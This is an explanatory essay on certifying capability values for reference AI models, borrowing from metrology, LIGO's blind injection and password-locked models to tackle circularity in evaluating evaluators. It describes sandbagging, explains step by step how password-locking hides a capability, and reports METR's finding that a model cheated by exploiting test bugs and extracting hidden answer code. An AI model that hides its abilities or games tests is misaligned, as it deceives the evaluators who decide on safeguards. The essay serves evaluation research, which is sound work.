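# Assigning certified capability values to reference AI models without circularity

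## What a certified value is, and how the circle arises for AI models

A reference model is an AI model with a stated capability value. An organiser gives the model to people who evaluate AI systems, withholds the value, and checks whether they find the capability. Developers and governments rely partly on test results to decide on safeguards, and sometimes to decide whether to release a model. An evaluator who reports that a model cannot do something may have found a real limit or may have tested badly, and a model of known ability would help to tell these cases apart. But people usually learn what a model can do by evaluating it, and evaluation is the skill that the exercise should be testing.

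Analytical chemists have run exercises of this kind for decades, and metrology, the science of measurement, supplies most of the vocabulary.

### Cadmium in rice flour

Suppose a producer bottles a batch of milled rice flour to sell to laboratories that check food for cadmium, a toxic metal. (All figures in this example are invented.) The producer must first define the measurand, the quantity the laboratories will measure. "Cadmium in the flour" is too vague. It could mean all the cadmium or only the part that dilute acid dissolves, and the amount could be per kilogram of dried flour or of flour as it leaves the bottle. Two competent laboratories could read the phrase differently and report different numbers. The producer chooses total cadmium in milligrams per kilogram of dried flour.

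Some quantities are defined by the procedure used to measure them. *Reference materials* (2023), the final draft of an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on certificates, calls such a quantity an operationally defined measurand. The procedure must be documented and widely accepted, and only results from that same procedure are comparable. Crude fibre in food and extractable lead in soil are examples, whereas total cadmium does not depend on the method a laboratory uses. An AI model's score under one fixed set of test software and one fixed budget is also a quantity of this kind, a protocol-defined value.

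The flour becomes a reference material once the producer has shown that it is fit for its purpose. Under the definitions in ISO's *Reference materials* (2015), it must be homogeneous, meaning that its cadmium content is uniform across the bottles, and stable, meaning that this content stays within stated limits for a stated time in storage. The producer must also determine the value, a step called characterisation, and estimate its uncertainty. ISO's *Reference materials* (2024) gives guidance on these steps and on metrological traceability, the chain of comparisons that links a result to an agreed reference such as the kilogram.

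A standard uncertainty is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Suppose the measurements of the flour contribute 0.003 mg/kg, differences between bottles 0.002, slow change in storage 0.001 and change in transport another 0.001. If these are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

u = √(0.003² + 0.002² + 0.001² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.004 mg/kg

If the measured content is 0.200 mg/kg, the producer can then say that the true content probably lies between 0.192 and 0.208 mg/kg. This range extends two standard uncertainties either side of the measured value, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence if the errors follow a normal distribution.

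ISO's *Reference materials* (2026), the vocabulary standard ISO 33400, replaced the 2015 vocabulary in June 2026 and revised the definitions of "certified reference material" and "certified value". *ISO/TC 334とISO 33400シリーズ規格について* (齋藤, 2026), a talk to a Japanese metrology club that March, compared the final draft's wording with the old one. In the draft, a certified value is one determined by a metrologically valid procedure, accompanied by statements of uncertainty and traceability, and identified by the producer as certified in the accompanying document. A certified reference material is any reference material with at least one such value. 齋藤 remarks that the new definition starts from the value, whereas the older one started from the material. The flour may therefore have a certified value for cadmium and an uncertified one for lead. Applied to AI, an issuer would certify one number about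 a model for one purpose, rather than the model itself, and the certificate would not support any other number.

### Scoring a laboratory against a value

In a proficiency test an organiser sends the same flour to many laboratories and scores their results against an assigned value. In ISO 13528, its standard on the statistics of these tests, ISO (2022) defines an assigned value merely as the value attributed to a property of the test item, so an assigned value need not be a certified one. Thompson (2006), in a protocol for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, adds some rules of conduct. Participants do not learn the assigned value until the reporting deadline has passed, and they must use the method they use for routine work, with no special version for the test. The usual score is

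z = (x − xₐ) / σₚ

where x is the laboratory's result, xₐ the assigned value and σₚ a standard deviation that the organiser chooses according to what the results are for. Food inspection might tolerate a σₚ of 0.020 mg/kg. A laboratory that reports 0.130 for the flour then gets z = −3.5. About 95% of scores should fall between −2 and 2 if laboratories perform as σₚ supposes, and a score beyond 3 in either direction means that the laboratory should look for the cause and correct it.

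This reading assumes that xₐ lies very close to the true value, as Thompson makes explicit. Suppose the organiser takes xₐ from a laboratory whose acid leaves a quarter of the cadmium in undissolved residue, so that xₐ is 0.150. A careful participant who dissolves everything reports 0.200 and scores +2.5, which is grounds for suspicion. A participant with the same weak acid reports 0.150 and scores a perfect zero. Chemists can catch the fault by using the same acid on a similar flour whose total cadmium content is certified, or by dissolving the residue with a stronger acid and measuring the cadmium in it. A method's recovery is the share of the metal that it finds.

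### Elicitation, and how it falls short

Elicitation, the work of making a model show what it can do, corresponds to dissolving the flour. A language model's score on a set of tasks also depends on how evaluators test it. They can reword the instructions, add worked examples, let the model run code or search files, give it more computation to reason with, or allow several attempts and a way of choosing among them. The software that supplies these things and marks the answers is called the harness. A model that fails a long calculation when it has to answer at once may get it right with a code interpreter, and an evaluator who never supplied one would wrongly record that the model can't do it. This is under-elicitation, where a model scores lower than it could because the evaluator's methods fell short. A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its ability when tested, either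 as its own strategy or because someone trained it to.

Unlike prompts and tools, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, by training it further on chosen examples. A short round of fine-tuning on solved tasks can elicit an ability that no prompt had brought out, but it can also teach the model an ability it lacked. A high score after fine-tuning therefore does not establish what the model could do before.

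### Five ways to assign the value

ISO 13528 lists five ways of arriving at an assigned value, and each has a counterpart for AI models.

Formulation means mixing the test item from known ingredients. For example, the organiser adds a weighed amount of cadmium to flour that contains none and calculates the content from the weights. The preparation is harder than the calculation. IAS's *Characterization and Assignment of property Values* (2021), an accreditation body's slides on the standard for producers of reference materials, points out that the producer has to know the purity of the ingredients, confirm that the blank material is blank, and guard against changes between buying the ingredients and mixing them. The AI counterpart is a model whose developer added or hid a capability by a process that determines its size. The counterpart of the blank flour is a control model known on independent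 grounds to lack the capability.

An organiser can also use a certified reference material as the test item and adopt its certified value. Thompson calls this quick and simple, and the value is usually independent of what participants report. But participants may recognise the material and look up the value, and proficiency tests are most useful in fields where certified materials are scarce. For AI, the organiser would hand out a model that already has a certified value, but no such model appears to exist. As of October 2026, no metrology institute, standards body or government AI institute is publicly known to have certified one. The definition of a test item does not rule out a model, since ISO includes a "data set or other information" among the things an organiser may send out. But anyone who wants to issue the first certificate has to build the procedure from the rules of metrology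 and the techniques AI researchers have developed for hiding abilities in models and drawing them out.

A single laboratory may measure the item and supply the value. For AI, this would be one institute that tries as hard as it can to elicit the model's best performance and reports the score. AI evaluation is far from meeting the conditions that IAS lists for certifying a value from one procedure in one laboratory without a closely matched reference material for comparison. The laboratory must understand the procedure completely, so that it can rule out unknown effects. It must also have an equation that contains every relevant influence and does not rely heavily on factors found only by experiment, such as the recovery rate given as an example in the slides. No equation links prompts, tools and computation to a model's ability, and nobody has measured the thoroughness of an elicitation,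 which is in effect a recovery rate.

The organiser can instead ask several expert laboratories to measure the material and take the value on which they agree. For AI models, the counterpart is a group of strong evaluation teams that all elicit the same model. Experts can catch one another's gross errors, but Thompson warns that if they use routine procedures, their results will tend to be no better than those of most participants. Someone also has to decide who the experts are. In metrology, a laboratory must show its competence with evidence independent of its measurements on the candidate material. IAS states that data from the study cannot be used both to prove that the laboratories are competent and to assign the value. Past proficiency tests and results on other certified materials count as evidence, but an AI evaluation team has neither, because both require reference models.

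The last way is to compute a consensus value from the results of all participants. For AI, this would be some average of the scores that all the evaluators under test reported. It costs least and is the most exposed to circularity, because the evaluators being tested also determine the value they are tested against. ISO permits it but finds that, in general, values chosen independently of the participants offer advantages. One reason, according to Thompson, is that only an independent value can reveal that the whole population is biased. Kuselman and Fajgelj argue that a scheme with fewer than 30 laboratories should rely on certified reference materials whose composition the participants do not know, and a first proficiency test for AI evaluators would very probably have fewer than 30 entrants.

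### The circle

For an AI model whose value came from elicitation, the argument runs as follows.

1. The organiser judges an evaluator by the difference between the evaluator's score and an assigned value.
2. The assigned value is itself a score that somebody obtained by eliciting the model.
3. Nobody knows how thorough that elicitation was.
4. So when the evaluator scores higher or lower than the assigned value, nothing in the difference shows which of the two is wrong.

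The algebra is short. ISO models a participant's result as the true value plus an error, x = μ + ε. If the assigned value comes from the same kind of work, it has an error too, xₐ = μ + εₐ, and the subtraction removes the one thing that everybody wanted to know:

x − xₐ = ε − εₐ

A score below the certified value may mean that the evaluator under-elicited the model, or that whoever set the value let answers leak into the prompts or fine-tuned the model until it learned something new. A score above the value could come from the same errors with the roles reversed. If the score matches the value, both elicitations may have been excellent, or both may have fallen equally short, just as the two laboratories with weak acid agreed perfectly about the flour.

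Premise 3 closes the circle. The natural way to find out how thorough an elicitation method is would be to try it on a model of known capability, but no such model exists yet. Adding more teams does not help by itself. According to IAS, most ways of combining results assume that the differences between them are random. Teams that use similar prompts and harnesses are likely to miss the same abilities, and averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares.

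Every measured value depends on other measurements. The cadmium figure depends on balances, the purity of calibration solutions and an analyst's skill with a spectrometer, and chemists don't call that circular. Such dependence is harmless when the value rests on methods other than the one under test, so that a fault in the participant's method would not also be in the value. This is why IAS asks for at least two substantially different measurement principles in a study that combines methods. It also asks for variation in how laboratories prepare samples as well as in how they quantify the metal, because two spectrometers of different design offer little protection if the flour for both was prepared with the same weak acid.

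For AI models, circularity depends on which parts of the evaluator's method were also used to assign the certified value. If organiser and evaluator both use the same marking program and it wrongly rejects some correct answers, both scores come out too low by a similar amount. Neither score is then a reliable measure of the model's true ability, but the error largely cancels when the two are compared, and that comparison is what tests the evaluator's elicitation. If they share a prompting method, the comparison is a poor test of elicitation, because the evaluator can match the certified value while missing the same capabilities the organiser missed. A similar problem arises when an evaluator practises on a reference model. An older edition of the ISO vocabulary, ISO (2008), noted that one reference material cannot serve for both calibration and validation in the same measurement procedure.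 Likewise, an evaluator who has tuned a harness on a reference model can no longer use that model to test the harness.

### Model R

In an invented example, a developer has password-locked model R, that is, trained it to perform well only when its input contains a chosen string and like a weaker model otherwise. When R is tested on 400 tasks, it solves 240 (60%) with the password and 88 (22%) without it. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the sampling part of the standard uncertainty is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, for the higher figure and about 2.1 for the lower.

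The organiser gives model R to an evaluator and keeps the password. The evaluator tries prompts, tools and perhaps fine-tuning, and reports 35%. The organiser already knows that model R can solve 60% of the tasks, having learned this by typing in the password, which takes no skill at finding hidden abilities. This time, the 25-point shortfall can therefore be attributed to the evaluator. The 60% still depends on the task set, the marking program and whatever ordinary prompts the organiser used alongside the password, but it doesn't depend on skill at finding what the lock hides.

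Suppose another evaluator reports 70%. That is 40 tasks more than the organiser saw with the password, a difference of about four times the sampling uncertainty, and the password can't show the reason for it. The evaluator's fine-tuning may have taught model R something, or model R may already have been able to solve 70% of the tasks but not when given the organiser's plain prompts, even with the password. Results obtained with the password show what model R does when unlocked, which may be less than the most it can do, and an issuer has to decide which of the two to certify.

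## Deciding which quantity the certificate will state

The invented figures for model R (60% with the password, 22% without it, 70% after one evaluator's fine-tuning) can all be correct, because each is the value of a different quantity. An issuer has to choose which quantity to certify before measuring anything.

### Four candidate quantities

The narrowest candidate is a protocol-defined value, which is the model's expected score on specified tasks under one harness, one set of prompts and one budget. The expected score is the average over many repetitions, since a model's answers vary from run to run.

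A broader candidate is the best score that any method of a stated kind could bring out at a stated cost. Write s(m, e) for the expected score of model m when someone elicits it with method e. Let E be a class of methods, such as all prompts and tools that leave the weights alone, and let B be a budget. Then

C(m; E, B) = sup { s(m, e) : e in E, cost(e) ≤ B }

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no score in the class exceeds. For a finite list of methods, it is the highest score. Every method in E that someone has tried within the budget gives a lower bound on C, apart from sampling error. Failed attempts never give an upper bound, because a better method may remain untried. C cannot fall when the class or the budget grows, because all the old methods are still available. If E contains a single method, C is the protocol-defined value.

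The issuer also has to say what the budget B covers. Typing model R's password takes no effort, but finding it without help could take more resources than any evaluator has. If B covers only the running of a method, C for model R is about 60% or more at the organiser's budget. If B also has to cover the search, C describes what an outsider could achieve starting without the password, and it may be far lower. An issuer who wants to test how well evaluators search should count only the running of a method towards B, and limit the search separately.

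*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines capability informally, without specifying a budget. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. In their example of translating single words from French into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Model R's password is reasonable by this test because it holds no information about the tasks, so model R possesses whatever ability it shows when unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition makes absence hard to establish, because a prompt that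 nobody has found might still work.

They also point out that the definition covers abilities people could misuse through an API, which returns a model's answers without giving access to its weights, but not abilities that someone with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. To cover those abilities, the issuer can certify the model's score after a stated amount of further training on stated examples, though this training may teach the model new abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

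### Whether a fixed procedure removes the circle

Certifying a protocol-defined value seems to remove the circularity. If the quantity is the expected score under a written procedure, it doesn't depend on how thoroughly the issuer elicits the model's capabilities, and the only remaining sources of error are sampling and mistakes in carrying out the procedure. Chemists already work this way with impact toughness and enzyme activity, two more of ISO's examples of operationally defined measurands. If the flour producer had certified the amount of cadmium that dilute acid extracts in one hour, the laboratory with the weak acid would not have made a mistake.

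The argument is sound, but accepting it changes what the exercise tests. Suppose an organiser certifies model R at 22% under a fixed harness without the password, gives evaluators the harness, and sets σₚ at 4 percentage points. An evaluator who runs the harness as written and reports 22% gets a perfect score of zero without finding any of the ability that the lock hides. Another evaluator ignores the instructions, looks for hidden ability and reports 35%. This evaluator gets z = (35 − 22)/4 ≈ 3.3 and has to look for a fault in their work. The exercise now rewards following instructions, but people wanted reference models in order to find out which evaluators are good at finding hidden ability.

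Someone who favours fixed procedures can reply that following one is harder than it sounds, and worth certifying for its own sake. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result in a form that simplifies to

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's underlying ability, p the prompting or agent protocol, r the computing budget, j the judge or marking procedure and ε an error. The function h itself depends on the benchmark and its version. A change in any of these can move the score while the model stays the same. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, add the means of access, settings such as temperature (which controls how much randomness enters the answers) and, where it applies, the hardware. Two laboratories that report different scores for one model may have differed in any of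 these without noticing. A model with a certified protocol-defined value would show which of them had departed from the procedure. A laboratory that cannot reproduce a documented score also gives little reason to trust its failure to find something.

This reply justifies a certificate for competent execution, provided that nobody reads it as evidence of a thorough search. Such a certificate would cover an operationally defined measurand, which by ISO's definition requires a widely accepted procedure, and few AI test procedures are accepted that widely. ISO also requires the accompanying document to include the procedure for such a measurand, whereas for other measurands it lists the measurement methods only under "other useful information".

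### How far the definition moves the number

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has two headline scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 37 points apart. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal as it plays. Scores compare the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% under a "Standard" harness and 99.9% under a "Provider Adapter" harness. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

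The better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, affected the score much less than the harness did. With that setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, well above its best result under the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and switched on compaction. OpenAI attributes the lower score to two features of the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI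 recommends that evaluators use the settings of its own products. It has an interest in higher scores, but its diagnosis fits what ARC Prize later measured on Astra.

ARC Prize reasonably uses its two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different developers through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context management its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and states which harness produced each. Comparisons can mislead when that information is left out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. Under the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and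 7.8%, which is still a large gain.

In the notation above, these results concern the class E. Astra's highest recorded score is 62.7% if E contains only the Standard harness and 99.9% if it contains both harnesses.

A second case concerns the marking rule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability at software work as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. The model had often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

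| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. Noise explains only part of the disagreement, because a run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability the task was not designed to measure. METR also believes that the prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats, so an issuer could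 change the number again by rewriting the instructions. The issuer should therefore specify how cheating is treated when defining the quantity, before seeing what value each choice produces.

### Score as a curve over budget

The best score C(m; E, B) has a separate value for every budget B, and a certificate with one number discards all but one of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much this loses. There McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gathered results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets. They counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For run i, let sᵢ be the final score and κᵢ the token count at which the run first reached it. With N runs, the curve is

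S(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When the marking is simply right or wrong, S(t) is the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by token t.

The curves differed greatly in shape. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. All ten models that attempted AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

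These differences also affect the figures that governments read. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best current models could handle cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability at 2.5 million tokens per task, and of roughly 14 hours at 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI therefore states the token limit when it reports a trend, as in its February 2026 estimate that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months "given a 2.5M token limit".

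A curve is useful to an organiser mainly because it helps show whether a low score came from a small token budget or a poor search. Suppose the evaluator who reported 35% for model R allowed 1 million tokens per task, while the organiser allowed 10 million. The evaluator's result is 25 points below the single value of 60%. But if model R with the password solves only 38% of the tasks at 1 million tokens, the evaluator found nearly everything that its budget permitted. It needs a larger budget, and there is little sign that its search was poor.

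The organiser can draw such a curve without running a separate experiment for every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends taking one completed run and imposing lower limits on it afterwards. Suppose model R with the password had solved 228 of 400 tasks by 5 million tokens and 240 by 10 million, a gain of 3 percentage points. Because the same runs supply both figures, the sampling uncertainty of the gain is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or about 0.9 points. With two separate samples of 400 tasks, it would be about 3.5 points, which is larger than the gain itself. A method designed for 5 million tokens might have solved more tasks than the first half of a longer run did, so the points at lower budgets are themselves lower bounds on C.

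McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has levelled off by its slope at the largest budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens is g, and growth is called weak if g is below 1. For model R, g is 3/0.301, or about 10, so the certificate should report the 60% as a lower bound on what the unlocked model can do.

A flat curve may reflect a cap on the number of turns or a harness that manages memory badly, so it is weaker evidence of a capability limit than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues attribute every plateau to their protocol and leave open that another method would do better. More spending also does not reliably raise the score. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success rose with spending on Cybench, an offensive security benchmark, but that the highest-spending runs did not necessarily score best on BOTS v1, a defensive one. Under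 ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The issuer should therefore plot the best result obtained at or below each budget.

The definition of the class E must also specify what help the model receives during a run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers, and in one condition told them after each answer whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for attacks on computer systems, because an attacker usually learns whether an attempt has worked. But a person asking an expert question has no answer key, so a score with feedback would overstate what they could get from the model.

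Large token budgets are expensive but not prohibitive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 400 tasks would cost around $20,000. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only after between 10 million and 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and a certificate would need more runs than AISI needed to show the trend.

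A curve alone does not remove the circularity, because every point on it can come from a poor search. For model R, the password rules out that possibility for the locked ability, at each budget separately.

### What it means to have a capability

Readers will take the number on a certificate as evidence of what the model can do, so the issuer needs a theory of what such a claim means, even if the certificate reports only the number. Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a conditional analysis in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried.

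Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in this way, but Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer objected that a person may be unable to try. Someone with a severe phobia might manage to pick up a snake if she tried, but if she cannot try, it seems wrong to say that she can do it. A similar doubt applies to model R, because its score without the password does not show whether it is trying. A quantity defined by a class of methods avoids the question, because it requires only that some permitted input brings out good answers. Someone still has to decide which inputs to permit, and "reasonable" is too vague for a certificate. One workable rule is to give the same prompt to a control model that lacks the ability, and to exclude the prompt if it helps that model too. This rule would exclude a French–English dictionary but permit model R's password.

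The issuer also needs to define "reliably" as a specific success rate. METR's horizon uses a 50% success rate, and AISI's cyber horizon uses 80%. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. An issuer who gave model R credit for any task it solved at least once in five attempts would probably certify more than 60%.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, approach the matter from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. They argue that every benchmark score presupposes a theory of capability, and that most evaluators adopt classical test theory without saying so. That theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages to zero. For AI models, Jo and Wilson add terms for effects that are not random:

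φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score on question i and θᵢ the true one. The other terms are the shifts caused by the phrasing xᵢ, settings h such as temperature, and the context c, plus the remaining random error εᵢ. Repeating the same prompt averages out εᵢ but not the shifts. Most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question, so the usual error bar doesn't include the effect of phrasing. Under item response theory, an alternative to averaging that accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers, two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Jo and Wilson decline to name a correct theory, and ask evaluators to state the one they use.

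Their proposal does not fit well with C, the best score within a budget. To remove the effect of phrasing, they assume that the shifts average to zero over natural ways of asking the question, so their true score is an average, whereas C is a maximum. Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks on average over ten phrasings and 60% under the best of them. An ordinary user can use the first figure to judge what to expect, and a government can use the second to judge what a determined user could get. Neither figure is a corrected version of the other. The maximum is the right choice for a test of elicitation, because the evaluator's job is to find the phrasing that works.

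Perrier (2025) concludes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose to measure it with. Once an issuer has stated what the certificate is for, it can rule out most of the candidate quantities, so the choice is not arbitrary.

| Purpose of the certificate | Quantity to certify | What the issuer must fix | Dependence that remains |
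|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a laboratory can run a published test correctly, or compare models on equal terms | Protocol-defined value | Harness, prompts, budget, marking rule, versions | The procedure's blind spots, which issuer and evaluator share; harmless if nobody reads the value as a ceiling |
| Test how thoroughly an evaluator searches without changing the weights | Best score C(m; E, B), as a curve over B | Permitted methods, feedback, what counts as cost, treatment of cheating | The issuer's own search, unless the model's construction supplies the value |
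| Test whether an evaluator can uncover a hidden ability through prompts alone | Score under a reasonable prompt | A rule for which prompts supply the ability themselves | The choice of rule, and the control model used to apply it |
| Test evaluators who judge what people could do with access to the weights | Score after limited further training | Training examples, amount of training, separate test tasks | Uncertainty over whether the training taught the ability |

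## Building a model whose capability is known from its construction

An issuer who builds the model knows something about it that evaluators do not, just as a chemist who weighs cadmium into clean flour knows how much the flour contains. Sociologists and philosophers of science have already argued, in the case of gravitational waves, about whether this kind of knowledge can break a circularity.

### The experimenters' regress

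In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins described what he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists accept a result as correct if a good instrument produced it, and they call an instrument good if it gives correct results. When nobody knows the correct result in advance, neither judgement can come first. *The experimenters' regress* (Godin and Gingras, 2002) summarises Collins as holding that scientists have no formal criteria, independent of the experiment's outcome, for deciding whether an apparatus works, and that they end such disputes by negotiation, in which careers and interests play a part. The same circularity threatens a certified capability value for an AI model, because the value is accepted as correct if a good elicitation method produced it, and the method is called good if it gives correct values.

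Collins's strongest case was that of the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have observed gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events among stars. Six other experiments failed to find them. Either Weber's detector was responding to something else or the other six were not good enough, and nobody could tell which because there was no known gravitational wave to test the detectors on.

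Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replies that the critics had the best available substitute, acoustic pulses of known energy. His account, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998, with Slobodan Perovic), is one party's version of the dispute. The critics put these pulses into their detectors and detected them. Weber could not, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. Weber had also admitted a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences in data that were recorded four hours apart. Franklin thinks physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons, even though they applied no formal rule.

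Collins denies that a surrogate signal, such as an acoustic pulse, can give an independent reason to trust an instrument, because the surrogate may not resemble the real signal. Weber suggested that real gravitational waves came in longer pulses than anyone expected, and that his analysis was better at finding those. His critics looked for long pulses, ran his analysis on their own data, and still found nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin concedes that the case was atypical. He argues that the surrogate is plainly adequate in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to establish its adequacy when it is in doubt.

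Franklin's reply succeeds, but it doesn't show that the instrument is reliable in general. Inserting a known pulse shows whether a method can detect pulses of that kind, whatever real waves are like, but not whether it can detect other kinds. Similarly, planting an ability in a model shows whether an evaluator can find abilities of that kind. Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones is a separate question about the test item.

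Collins also described a case in which the circle was easy to break. A physicist called Harrison had great trouble building copies of a laser, but nobody disagreed about whether one was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete. A model's success on a task with a checkable answer is similar, because if its program passes the tests, the model can write that program. The regress applies to failures, since a model may fail because it lacks the capability or because of how the attempt was made.

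### LIGO's blind injection

In 2010 the scientists who ran the LIGO and Virgo detectors, in the United States and Italy, tested their whole search with a simulated signal. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed beforehand that a few chosen colleagues could secretly add one signal, several or none to the data. The details would stay in a sealed envelope until the searches were complete.

On 16 September 2010, the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded a strong signal that looked like a gravitational wave. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that it was a test signal, which a few people chosen for the task had injected by moving the detectors' mirrors in step, as a passing wave would. The analysts, who did not know this, calculated that noise would imitate such an event less than once in 7,000 years, and they found no instrument fault that could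 explain it. They wrote a paper announcing a discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. The collaborations learned that the signal was an injection on 14 March 2011, when they opened a sealed envelope in front of about 300 people.

An organiser of a test for AI evaluators could copy most of this. Because the envelope might have been empty, the analysts could not assume there was something to find, and an organiser can get the same effect by including models with nothing hidden. The exercise also made a negative result somewhat more credible. With the injection removed, the collaborations had no detections of gravitational waves, and they published upper limits on how often such mergers occur. The search had found the injected signal, but that signal was strong, so finding it was little evidence that the search could detect weak ones. An organiser who hides only large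 abilities will likewise learn little about whether an evaluator can find small ones.

The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. The envelope showed that the injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star merging with a black hole elsewhere in the sky. Within hours, the scientists traced the disagreement to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. Once they accounted for these errors, the analysis recovered the right values. The error was therefore in the assigned value, although the participants had at first seemed to be wrong. The scientists could establish this because they could inspect the injection software, and its faults had nothing to do with the methods under test.

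### Password-locking, step by step

Password-locking is the closest counterpart for language models. Greenblatt and colleagues use it to build a hidden capability into a model. They call a capability hidden from a party if some reasonable prompt brings it out and that party does not know the prompt.

1. They take a capable base model and train it further on the task, so that there is as much ability to hide as possible. The result is the strong policy (a policy is a way of answering prompts). For programming tasks, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on answers from GPT-4.
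2. They take a much weaker model, Pythia-1B for programming, and train it to imitate the strong one. Without this step the weak model often makes no meaningful attempt at the task. The result is the weak policy.
3. They collect answers from both policies to problems of the same kind.
4. They train the capable base model on a mixture. A plain problem goes with a weak answer, and a problem with the password before and after it goes with a strong answer.
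5. They measure the locked model, with and without the password, on problems that they have kept apart from all the training.

If x is a problem, y an answer and pwd the password, the training set is

D = {(x, y) : y from the weak policy} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y from the strong policy}

The problems in the two halves come from the same distribution, so the password is the model's only cue for which policy to follow. Greenblatt and colleagues used 40% of their problems for locking, 10% for training the weak model, 30% for attempts to unlock the model without the password, and 20% for measuring the results. An issuer needs a similar division, because if the locked model had seen the test problems during step 4, its score with the password would partly reflect memory.

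The issuer assigns the model the score it gets with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues treat this score as the ceiling that an elicitation method should reach, and they judge each method by how much of the gap it closes. They tested this on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding the mistake in a piece of code. They also trained small locked models from scratch on a toy task, with broadly similar results. The issuer knows everything that a model trained from scratch has seen, but such a model can do very little.

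### Cedar, Oak and Yew

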